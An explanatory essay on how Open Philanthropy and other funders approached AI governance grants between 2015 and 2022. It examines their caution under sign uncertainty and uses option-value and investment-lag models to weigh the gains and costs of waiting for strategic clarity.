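# Waiting for strategic clarity: how philanthropy funded AI governance before 2023, and what the caution gained and cost

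## The decision funders faced between 2015 and 2022

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how AI development affects society. Governments and companies do most of the governing, but philanthropists fund some of the work around it. From about 2015, a few of them did so because they feared catastrophes from AI far more powerful than any that existed then. Until 2022 they spent less on this than they were willing to. One reason they gave was that they could not tell which policies would make the arrival of such AI go better or worse.

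Grants in this field mostly pay for people's time. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written by Luke Muehlhauser in 2020, describes what Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, had been funding. It supported research on how AI might develop and which policies would help, for example at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It also funded research and advocacy for the few aims Muehlhauser's team had come to favour, such as better methods for gaining high confidence that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. Other grants paid for scholarships and career advice that brought new people into the field, and for training and advice for officials, such as the seminars on AI that the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, ran for congressional staff.

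### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and in November 2025 it took the name Coefficient Giving (2025). AI was one cause among many, alongside malaria, farm animals and pandemics. It sat in what the organisation called its longtermist portfolio until 2023 and its global catastrophic risks portfolio afterwards. (Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority.)

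Open Philanthropy's staff investigated possible grants and recommended them, but the organisation did not own the money. In 2016, a recommendation needed the approval of Tuna and of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, as Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. It then usually went to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a public charity pays out grants on the donors' advice. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* names Tuna and Moskovitz as the main source of that fund's money and as members of the organisation's boards. Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Tuna later told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she had always wanted the research to be open to other donors too. So when Open Philanthropy is said to have "funded" a think tank, its staff recommended the grant and, in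 most cases, Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune paid for it. A staff member's doubts about a policy could therefore keep a great deal of money away from it.

The other funders were smaller or short-lived. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, pooled donations and made mostly small grants. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' payout report *May 2021* (2021). At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, begun in 2019, independent assessors recommend grants and donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supply the money. The fund expected to distribute $8 million to $12 million in a single round in late 2021, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021).

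The FTX Future Fund drew on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022 with a plan to give at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, though the recipients included a vaccine company and groups promoting effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's team resigned.

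Money also passed between these funders. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023). *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) records $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A few wealthy donors supplied most of the field's money, so if Open Philanthropy hesitated over a policy, few other foundations could make up the difference.

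### What the funders had to decide

Funders were worried about a technology that did not exist yet, so they needed a name for it that did not depend on how it would work. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Software that could do most of the jobs people held in 2016, at similar cost, would qualify. So would software that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that importance, or an AI surveillance system powerful enough to reorder society. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and called that estimate only moderately robust.

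Grants cannot directly produce a good outcome from transformative AI, so funders have to choose an **intermediate goal** and hope that reaching it improves the outcome. One of Muehlhauser's examples was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. This might reduce catastrophic risk, for instance by making developers test their systems before release, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation.

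A funder with a goal like that faces two uncertainties. The campaign for regulation might fail, in which case the funder loses money and time, or it might succeed and do harm. Muehlhauser calls the second **sign uncertainty**, because the funder does not know whether the result would be positive or negative. Skilled grantees make failure less likely, but they do not protect against this second risk, since their skill also makes a harmful law more likely to pass.

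A funder has **strategic clarity** when it knows enough about which intermediate goals are worth pursuing to spend large sums on them. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) said the lack of it was one of three bottlenecks that kept his team from spending as fast as it wanted. Open Philanthropy could have had this clarity without every specialist agreeing. For example, it could have backed US and European regulation over the objections of half the field if it had good enough reasons of its own to expect developers to comply rather than move elsewhere. But Muehlhauser took the specialists' disagreement as a sign that nobody had such reasons.

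These doubts affected spending through the **funding bar**, the minimum expected benefit per dollar that a grant must reach. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, traced the bar to a requirement that a grant look clearly better than giving the same sum in cash to some of the poorest people in the world. For work that mainly benefited Americans, this meant more than $100 of economic value for each dollar spent. By 2021 Muehlhauser put the usual figure closer to $1,000. Longtermist grants had a separate threshold that Open Philanthropy was still working out, so any claim that a grant fell below it relied on an unsettled standard. If regulation seems almost as likely to harm as to help, the expected benefit can fall below almost any bar, however much is at stake.

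When a proposed grant missed the bar, donors gave the money to another cause or kept it for later. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that transformative AI might some day look more clearly imminent, and that there might then be billions of dollars' worth of good ways to reduce the risk. On this view, money withheld from a doubtful campaign in 2017 could fund a better one in 2025.

The caution is surprising given another of Open Philanthropy's principles, **hits-based giving**. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, said that the organisation would support work more than 90% likely to fail, because a few enormous successes could make up for all the failures. Muehlhauser's model of such a success came from the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation, its report on the Soviet arsenal impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and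 the programme that the two senators then created had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Part of the reason Open Philanthropy still held back on AI is that hits-based giving accepts the risk of grants that achieve nothing but gives no guidance on grants that might achieve the wrong thing. Karnofsky also paired boldness with a rule against big, irrevocable decisions based on unstable views, and in 2016 he described his own views on many of the underlying questions as unstable.

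In the meantime, the funders mostly did **field-building**, which meant supporting people, institutions and networks without committing to one policy. Berger and Oehlsen, two of Open Philanthropy's leaders, later wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious ways to improve matters in the early years. The organisation therefore funded academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists, including grantees who disagreed with one another about the risks. The hope was to build **governance capacity**, meaning trained people, credible institutions, contacts in government and worked-out proposals that are ready to use when a decision arises. A lawyer who understands both AI and the European Parliament, for example, is useful whether the right law turns out to be strict or lenient.

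Capacity takes years to build. A grant's **lead time** is the gap between when it is made and when its recipients can influence anything. Building capacity also carries sign uncertainty. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of these funders and their grantees, Campos and Schiff describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the community, closed one of its core programmes. It did so out of serious concern about whether the programme had done good or harm, since it might have helped to speed up AI.

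### Timeline

- 2015: Open Philanthropy begins to fund work on risks from AI.
- May 2016: Karnofsky announces that these risks will be a major priority for the year.
- 2017: The Long-Term Future Fund starts, and Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell.
- 2019: The Survival and Flourishing Fund starts with about $2 million that came originally from Tallinn.
- 2020: Muehlhauser explains in public why his team backs few specific policies.
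- July 2021: Muehlhauser describes the lack of strategic clarity as a bottleneck.
- February 2022: The FTX Future Fund launches.
- 10 November 2022: The Future Fund's team resigns, as Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported the next day.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Government and public attention to AI risk rises rapidly (the 2023 surge), and Open Philanthropy increases its governance grants.
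- April 2024: Karnofsky leaves Open Philanthropy.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- August 2026: EA Funds launches a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, by the date in Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

### What waiting avoided and what it left unbuilt

Whether the caution was sound depends on the harm that waiting avoided and the expertise it left undeveloped. If the funders had put tens of millions of dollars behind strict regulation in the United States and Europe in 2018, and the campaign had worked, development might have moved to less careful places. Waiting avoided that risk. But the same money might have produced, by 2023, a few dozen people with five years' practice in drafting rules for AI, and perhaps some knowledge of whether developers move abroad when the rules tighten. The funders could still spend the saved money in 2023,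 but it could not make up for the lost years of experience.

Judging what funders gained and lost by waiting requires a guess about what would otherwise have happened. Campos and Schiff explain that these funders measure a grant's impact as the difference between what followed and what would have followed without it. They show that this is hard to estimate even for a grant that was made. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and critics say the money sped up AI development, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised it elsewhere. A grant that was never made is harder to judge because there is no recipient to examine, and nobody can observe the harmful law it might have helped pass or the institute it might have helped open. Money might not have been enough to open an institute anyway, because qualified people were also scarce.

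Nobody can measure a fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe the way conservationists can count animals or climate campaigners can measure emissions. Grantmakers use indirect signs of progress instead, and which signs they choose depends on their views about strategy, as Campos and Schiff point out. Using those signs to settle a disagreement about strategy is therefore circular. Someone who already believes that regulation drives development abroad will count the absence of a campaign for regulation as a harm avoided, while someone who believes that developers would have stayed will count it as a loss.

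Evidence can still narrow the guesses. The funders' writings from the time show whether doubt about goals really held them back, or whether they lacked people and good applicants. Simple models can show how much a funder must expect to learn for waiting to be worthwhile. Grant records show where the money went, which matters because a funder can profess caution and still make very large bets. Open Philanthropy made several, and their results are the closest available test of what more spending might have done, though a funder presumably picks its most promising bets first. Surveys of specialists help show whether clarity was attainable at all. The surge of 2023 tested what had been built by then, and the later growth of funding and advocacy gives some view of the harms the funders had feared. Philanthropists in other fields have also had to act before they knew which policies would help,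 and in some of those fields the outcome is now known. Later judgments by funders and critics carry some weight too, though both knew by then how quickly AI had advanced.

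## The reasons funders gave at the time

In September 2015, before Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority, one of its researchers asked in *Differential Technological Development* (Beckstead, 2015) whether faster progress towards advanced AI would make human extinction more or less likely. Beckstead weighed two opposing effects. If advanced AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to make it safe. But safe advanced AI might also protect the world from other dangers, such as biological weapons, so an earlier arrival would mean fewer years of exposure to them.

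To compare the two effects, Beckstead used a survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe AI would end those other risks when it arrived. Each year sooner that AI arrives then removes 14/85, or about 0.16 points, of risk. He also supposed, for illustration, that twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, so each year of research lost adds 0.125 points. With these numbers, speeding up AI slightly lowers the total risk.

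Other guesses reverse the result. If AI had accounted for half of the 19% instead of about a quarter, each year gained would remove about 0.11 points of other risk and each lost year of research would add about 0.24, so slowing AI down would be safer. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's figures, and his model left out which country would get advanced AI first and how peaceful the world would be at the time. He concluded that the net effect was unclear. A funder of policy work who cannot tell whether AI should come sooner or later will struggle to judge a law whose main effect is to slow AI down.

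GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early report on the cause, lists three things a philanthropist could fund: technical safety research, research in fields such as law, economics and policy, and education related to that research. All three produce knowledge or trained people, which remain useful whatever the answer to the question about speed.

### Staff time, publicity and premature regulation

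Karnofsky made the public case for the cause in May 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He committed senior staff time to it more than money, because staff time was scarcer. Few grants were "shovel-ready" (quick for his staff to investigate and recommend), and he warned that the organisation might not recommend large sums for a long time.

Karnofsky also thought funders could easily do harm. If they raised the profile of AI risk, journalists might exaggerate it, as he believed some already had, and governments might then regulate too early or badly. AI researchers who opposed such rules might become hostile to any discussion of risk. That would have damaged the rest of the programme, since he wanted leading researchers to take on the technical safety work. His staff had requested 35 conversations with researchers outside their usual circle and held 25, partly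 to avoid this kind of mistake.

Karnofsky was less torn about regulation itself in 2016 than Muehlhauser would be in 2020. He thought regulating the AI of the day would probably be unhelpful or worse, because it would slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that anyone he might pay to talk about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw as much attention to the subject as they could.

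This argument was about the AI systems of 2016, and it gave little reason to delay working out what rules much more capable systems would need. Karnofsky seems to have accepted this. He was interested in supporting institutions that could publicly analyse whether and when governments should intervene, even if they concluded that governments should not do so for the foreseeable future. He thought premature regulation was already a risk, so keeping quiet would not remove it.

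Finding people to do that analysis was hard. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge of AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told an audience of effective altruists that the organisation was not sure how to build a field of AI strategy. He knew of no academic discipline whose members understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning together, and he described his grants in this area as "pretty scattered and experimental". Technical safety research was easier to fund because machine-learning departments already contained people with the right skills. Asked whether slowing AI down would be possible or wise, he doubted that philanthropists had the means and said it was still an open question whether it would be wise. Because Open Philanthropy did not know what to do, he thought it should develop full-time experts, so that nobody would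 have to invent a strategy in a panic later.

Karnofsky's annual reviews add a reason that had little to do with AI policy. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, published in early 2018, he expected total giving across all causes to stay at roughly $100 million or more a year, possibly for several years, while the organisation hired staff and worked out how to divide money between causes. He thought longtermist work would probably receive large sums eventually, but judged it less shovel-ready than work on nearer problems. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he reported a decision to hold more money in reserve instead of expanding budgets, until he and his colleagues had more "clarity and confidence". He wanted clarity about how to rank whole causes against one another, so the phrase is not evidence that doubts about AI policy were restraining the budget in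 2018.

### Muehlhauser's account of the problem

By December 2020 Muehlhauser led the governance grants, and the argument had come to centre on sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether pursuing a goal would do good or harm. Besides tighter regulation, Muehlhauser gave the example of speeding up AI in general, which might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources by increasing economic growth, or might leave too little time to prepare. Beckstead had asked much the same question five years earlier, and Muehlhauser still could not answer it.

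His team had come to favour a few goals, but he explained that it had no concrete list of them because its views on how each would affect the eventual outcome were still changing a great deal. He had met sign uncertainty (doubt about whether an action would help or harm) more often in governance than in technical safety research, and a chance of harm lowers the expected value of a grant. Even the governance work he most admired had presumably improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, and in most cases he was not certain it had improved them at all.

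His team instead chose four kinds of grant that it could make despite this doubt. Research could reveal which goals were worth having, field-building and training for officials could be useful whichever goals turned out to be right, and the team funded advocacy only for the few goals that already looked safe.

In July 2021 Muehlhauser wrote again, this time giving his personal views to readers who already knew the field. His team had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants, and he blamed three bottlenecks that made one another worse:

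- **Few suitable people.** Muehlhauser guessed that there were a few thousand longtermists in the world, compared with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States, and only some of them had the skills for AI governance. Most of his grants had therefore supported people who did not share his concern for the very long run.
- **Unclear goals.** He could have funded many more such people if he had known which goals to ask them to pursue.
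- **Research that is hard to hand to outsiders.** Researchers might have found those goals, but Muehlhauser had trouble defining projects that people without a longtermist outlook could usefully do. Usually this was because researchers approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they care about. In a minority of cases, part of the trouble was that some of the research might be dangerous to share.

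Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of the field. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress was safer, how AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe, and whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with methods like those of the time. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years before. In a footnote, he suggested that this was because the field now had more veterans and therefore more views. If so, people in the field might have been learning steadily even while they agreed less.

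Muehlhauser noted in another footnote that Open Philanthropy did not require such consensus before spending, so the decision to hold back was his team's own judgment about the evidence.

Muehlhauser guessed that if the period of most important decisions came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. He advised people to build credibility and experience in government and at leading companies before then, which left them only four years at the early end of his range. But he did not say in either post at what date, or level of confidence, his team would back contested goals without further clarity. He hoped for major breakthroughs on the bottlenecks within a few years, but admitted that several people, including himself, had already worked on strategy for years without clear progress.

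### An objection from July 2021

A forum user called weeatquince, who had helped governments make long-term decisions, replied to Muehlhauser's post on 17 July 2021. Weeatquince agreed that the field lacked clear goals but doubted that anyone had tried very hard to find them. Fields that plan far ahead, such as forestry and risk management, list possible goals, plan for several scenarios and rehearse decisions in exercises, and weeatquince had seen very little of this in AI governance. People at GovAI and similar organisations had said that nobody was doing such policy research. Weeatquince also claimed to have found sensible goals without much difficulty, for example that the people in charge of AI decisions should be well equipped to make them. One policy based on that goal was to set clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

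Muehlhauser replied two days later that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. He added that there was no consensus even on making governments better informed about AI, though some objectors thought this would make little difference rather than do harm.

The reply did little to show that the search for goals had been thorough, because outsiders could not check unpublished work. It also shows that uncertainty about whether the effects would be good or bad was only part of the disagreement, since some specialists expected small benefits. On the other side, weeatquince's example was close to the training for officials that Open Philanthropy already funded, and it did not help with the harder choice of whether to back strict regulation.

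### Four causes of slow spending

Open Philanthropy's staff named four causes in these years, and each would have needed a different remedy.

| Cause | Who stressed it | What would have eased it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Muehlhauser, 2020 and 2021 | Research on strategy, or a willingness to act on a disputed judgment |
| Few suitable people | Dewey, 2017; Muehlhauser, 2021 | Scholarships, fellowships and new institutions |
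| Staff time | Karnofsky, 2016 | More grantmakers |
| The funding bar | Muehlhauser, 2020 and 2021 | A lower bar |

Limited staff time was the main constraint in 2016. By 2020 Muehlhauser mentioned it only in a footnote, as one reason spending varied from year to year, and he put more stress there on which opportunities happened to turn up. Unclear goals were the main constraint in 2020 and 2021. Muehlhauser listed the shortage of people first in 2021, but he expected clearer goals to ease it, and his complaint about research was that clarity was hard to get. The funding bar blocked a grant only when doubts about the goal or the grantee had already lowered the expected benefit. "Waiting for strategic clarity" is a fair description of the governance team in 2020 and 2021, but a poor one of Open Philanthropy in 2016, when Karnofsky was short of staff and thought regulation premature.

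### The Long-Term Future Fund and its critics

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund explained their caution in August 2022, after a public complaint. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, weeatquince (2022) argued that the fund invited policy projects to apply but hardly ever funded new ones. weeatquince conceded that the evidence was circumstantial. The fund's public reports showed one grant for influencing policy, made in 2019 to weeatquince's own project. The fund had also turned down five applicants who looked competent, one of whom later got money from FTX.

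Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, confirmed that it regularly supported research on policy but that she set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers. She could think of only three such grants in the past year. She listed four ways these projects could do harm. They might promote a bad policy, make an issue partisan, give officials a poor impression of people who care about the long-term future, or become established so that people running better projects felt obliged to work through them. Her other reason was that many of the rejected projects concerned AI, and she did not think the field had very good concrete requests to make of policymakers.

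Her colleague Oliver Habryka was even more sceptical. He doubted that longtermists had achieved any real policy successes yet, and many people in government had told him that it was hard to think clearly there. He also disliked plans to place allies in government, which he considered somewhat uncooperative. Linch, who also worked for the fund, thought that people were much less confused about biosecurity policy than about AI policy. Muehlhauser had drawn the same contrast a year earlier.

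Ian David Moss, who knew the processes of at least three effective altruist grantmakers, thought they overrated the risks of acting. He argued that a bad idea rarely becomes law unchanged, because so many lobbyists, officials and journalists shape legislation. Carrick Flynn had just run for Congress with the backing of major Democratic donors, and Moss saw no sign that the campaign had made longtermism partisan. He complained more broadly that grantmakers almost never assessed the risk of not acting, including who would influence policymakers instead.

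Bergal conceded that most grants were very unlikely to produce a harmful law or a partisan split. She still worried that projects would make poor impressions or take a place other projects could have filled, but said the rejected ones had not seemed to have much upside anyway. Her concession is important because a harmful law is the central danger in Muehlhauser's argument, and she gave it little weight for the small projects that reached her fund. Moss's point about crowded politics also counts against his own side, however, because the crowd that blocks bad proposals blocks good ones too.

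In September weeatquince returned to the question of upside, citing a database of more than 250 policy proposals and claiming never to have run out of low-risk things to ask for on AI. But in the same comment, weeatquince gave British AI policy only a very small chance of reducing extreme risks, and said that none of the rejected applications the post relied on had been about AI. The complaint is therefore good evidence that the fund was wary of policy work in general, but weak evidence that it passed over promising work on AI.

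Muehlhauser also commented on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, broadly siding with Bergal. Their agreement counts for less than agreement between two separate funders would, because Bergal had linked to his 2021 post when she wrote that good requests were lacking, and Open Philanthropy supplied much of her fund's money. Other funders were more open to policy work, according to weeatquince, who advised applicants to try the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Future of Life Institute.

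### What public reasons can prove

All of these people wrote before ChatGPT appeared, so they were not making excuses in hindsight. Several of their statements were also unflattering. Dewey admitted that he did not know how to build the field, and Muehlhauser that he could not spend money as fast as he wanted. Their doubt about goals therefore seems to have been real.

The same statements are a poor guide to why any particular grant was made. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given great weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers, whose decisions rested on many judgment calls. The person who made the judgment did not always write the public explanation. For example, Open Philanthropy noted on its page about the 2018 class of its AI fellowship that the grant's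 investigator had reviewed the text but not written it.

Some reasons never became public. Bergal said her fund had sometimes declined a project because of private information about the people involved, without telling the applicant where the information came from. According to Habryka, nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish a write-up, so it often referred the good ones to private donors. He knew of at least $20 million in policy grants beyond Open Philanthropy's largest, so the public record may make funders look more cautious than they were. Karnofsky's fear of publicity could have had a similar effect, since a funder who expects loud talk of AI risk to lead to bad laws has a reason to sound reserved about regulation, whatever it plans to do.

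Open Philanthropy's stated reasons also cannot establish that it would have spent more if its goals had been clearer. Its spending is a better test. A funder held back mainly by uncertainty about whether its grants would help or harm should avoid large grants that might speed up AI, yet Karnofsky reported that $30 million of the roughly $40 million recommended for AI risk in 2017 went to OpenAI. That pattern fits a shortage of staff time better, because one very large grant usually takes fewer hours per dollar than many small ones.

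## When waiting pays: the arithmetic and the models

In a footnote to his 2020 post, Muehlhauser calculated how much a risk of harm reduces a grant's value. Suppose $1 million buys a 40% chance of 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of nothing. The expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If there is also a 20% chance of losing 100 units, which leaves a 40% chance of nothing, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units. Each unit then costs $50,000, twice as much as before, even though the grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

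This can decide whether a grant meets the funding bar. If a funder wants at least one unit of benefit for every $40,000, a $1 million grant has to produce 25 units. The first grant passes easily and the second fails. With a 40% chance of success, the funder could tolerate up to a 15% chance of harm. Moving one percentage point of probability from "nothing" to "harm" lowers the expected benefit by one unit, the same as moving one from "success" to "nothing".

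The footnote compares making a grant with not making it, but gives no reason to make the grant later. A funder needs a further reason to wait, such as expecting to know more in five years or expecting the same money to buy more by then.

### Harms as large as the hits

Muehlhauser set the possible harm equal to the possible benefit. He referred readers to Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) for more on sign uncertainty. Effective altruists commonly believe that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, a belief that makes hits-based giving attractive. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual grounds for this belief also imply that some projects do orders of magnitude more harm than merely useless ones.

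One of their arguments is that a project's effect is usually the product of many factors, so a few projects tend to have extreme effects. These can include large harms only if at least one factor can be negative. In AI policy, a law's effect on the risk of catastrophe is plausibly such a factor. The size of the country, the skill of the campaigners and the strictness of the law then magnify the result, whether good or bad.

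Their other main argument is that someone who takes on an important goal may crowd out a more competent person. If that person would have succeeded, the full value of that success is lost. Bergal had a version of this worry about policy projects at the Long-Term Future Fund. But the argument applies to ambitious projects in every field, including the technical safety research that Open Philanthropy funded more readily, so it cannot by itself explain special caution about governance.

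Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that anyone judging a class of projects should look at its worst members as well as its best. Suppose ninety-nine policy grants each do 10 units of good and the hundredth does 2,000 units of harm. Together they do a net 1,010 units of harm, but a funder who looked at a sample of ten would probably see ten modest successes.

The same reasoning gives funders a reason to act. If some laws would be disastrous, preventing one is as valuable as a great success, and Kokotajlo and Oprea say that stopping harmful projects may sometimes be the best thing an altruist can do. A funder that avoids policy because bad laws are possible also gives up the chance to stop bad laws that others propose.

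### Keeping the choice open

Economists have a standard account of when it is worth delaying an irreversible decision. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derived the best time to start an irreversible project whose costs and benefits both fluctuate. Environmental economists use a related idea for decisions such as clearing a forest. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, the owner of a forest does not yet know whether it contains something valuable, such as genetic information. If it does, preserving the forest is worth 320 in total and clearing it after a wait is worth 140. If it does not, preserving it is worth 60 and clearing it after a wait is still worth 140. An owner who waits to find out can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. An owner who commits now to preserving the forest forever gets 320 or 60, and one who clears it now can never get the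 320.

The benefit of waiting comes entirely from learning, so according to the OECD chapter, an owner who will never find out more gains nothing by delay. Waiting can also let irreversible things happen. In the chapter's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but neither can the chance to avoid warming that occurs during the delay. While AI funders waited, companies kept building AI systems, and governments kept forming habits of dealing with them.

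*Fluctuations in Uncertainty* (Bloom, 2013), a review of how uncertainty affects the economy, gives three conditions for waiting to have this kind of value. The decision must be hard to reverse, the decision-maker must be able to wait, and acting now must reduce the gain from acting later. A supermarket chain with an empty plot of land meets all three, because it can build only one shop there and can hold off until it knows whether a nearby housing development will go ahead. An online bookseller in the mid-1990s did not meet the second, because the first firm to establish itself would have a lasting advantage.

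A campaign for a national AI law fits the conditions for waiting fairly well. Repealing a law is hard, and a clumsy campaign can use up goodwill that a better one would need later. But the chance to act may not last, because a legislature that has just passed its first AI law may not return to the subject for years. A two-year grant to a research group fits the conditions much less well, because the funder can decline to renew it and the grant does little to reduce the value of other grants.

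Whether waiting pays also depends on how a funder learns. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes information available through separate research from information available only by acting. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down, so its owner should lean towards waiting. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the seabed holds oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling now. How much to drill depends on how quickly the information comes, since a few wells may be enough.

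AI governance has questions of both kinds. Researchers can study how a technology might develop without passing a law. Whether developers move abroad when rules tighten is harder to learn without one, though a funder could learn something from laws that others pass or from the history of other industries. If those sources are too weak, a funder might reasonably support a modest rule in one small jurisdiction, partly to see what happens.

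Fisher and Hanemann also warn that the value of waiting, though never negative when learning does not depend on acting, may be too small to outweigh the benefits of acting immediately. The few attempts to measure this value for forests give some support to their warning. In a study of Costa Rica described in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that it mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

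### Long lead times

Most of this theory assumes that someone who decides to act can act quickly. *Investment Lags*, a 1996 paper by Bar-Ilan and Strange, drops that assumption. The magazine CFO explains the paper's reasoning with house-building. If property prices shoot up, only the builders who started years earlier can sell during the boom. If prices collapse, a builder can often shelve the project or sell it half-finished. Starting early therefore offers a chance of a large gain and limits the loss, so greater uncertainty can make starting more attractive. Bloom's example is a company developing a drug. If the drug proves unsafe, the company cancels it and loses only what it has spent on research, but nothing limits the gain if demand is high.

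*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) roughly estimates the effect by modeling an electric utility deciding when to build power plants. When a plant takes one year to build, uncertainty about demand makes the utility wait longer and then build a bigger plant. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible inputs it makes the utility build slightly earlier and smaller. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) finds that this reversal happens only if the delay is long enough. Even then, uncertainty encourages investment only up to a point, after which more of it discourages investment.

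Firms do not seem to behave as though long lead times usually outweigh the reasons to wait. CFO describes a study by Luke Stein and Elizabeth Stone that followed 3,965 American firms from 1996 to 2011. It found that investment fell by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in its measure of uncertainty, and that hiring fell too. But research and development seemed to rise with uncertainty, according to Bloom. That fits the theory, since research takes years and firms can drop it. Still, what firms do is weak evidence of what a foundation should do.

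AI funders also did not know the odds. In the models above, the investor cannot foresee demand but knows the probabilities. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) models an investor who does not know the probabilities and plans for the worst of those she finds credible. In this model, an operational delay of δ years multiplies the payoff at which she should invest by e^((σκ − μ)δ), where μ is the payoff's expected growth rate, σ is its volatility and κ measures how unsure she is of the odds. If she expects the payoff to grow during the delay even on her worst assumption, σκ is less than μ, so the multiplier is below one and she should start sooner. If her worst assumption has the payoff shrinking, the multiplier is above one and a longer delay is a reason to hold out for a higher payoff. The usual argument for starting early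 can therefore fail for a very cautious funder who trusts none of its own estimates.

The comparison with house-building also depends on being able to stop. A funder can close a think tank or redirect its work at the cost of the money already spent, but a harmful law is harder to undo. The argument from lead time therefore supports early spending on governance capacity much more strongly than early spending on a contested law. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar point about AI. A strong AI safety community in China, for example, would be most useful if advanced AI is a long way off, but would probably take so long to develop that postponing the work has a downside.

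### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a policy goal has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm. An organisation able to pursue it costs money that would do 5 units of good elsewhere. If the funder waits, there is an 80% chance that it will still be possible to influence the decision later. A funder that has not built an organisation by then spends nothing on one, relies on whoever is available and gets half the effect.

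The funder has three options. It can campaign now, which is worth 60 − 40 − 5 = 15. It can keep its money and wait. Or it can pay for the organisation now but decide later whether to campaign.

If research is certain to reveal whether the goal is good, the funder will act only in the 60% of cases where it is. Waiting unprepared is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 50 = 24, and building the organisation is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 43. Now suppose research has only a one-in-five chance of giving an answer. Without an answer, the funder acts on its first estimate, which was worth 20 before the cost of the organisation. A prepared funder's later decision is then worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28. After allowing for the chance that the opportunity closes, building is worth 0.8 × 28 − 5 = 17.4, and waiting unprepared is worth half of 0.8 × 28, or 11.2.

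| Option | Research certain to give an answer | One-in-five chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign now | 15 | 15 |
| Wait unprepared | 24 | 11.2 |
| Build capacity, then choose | 43 | 17.4 |

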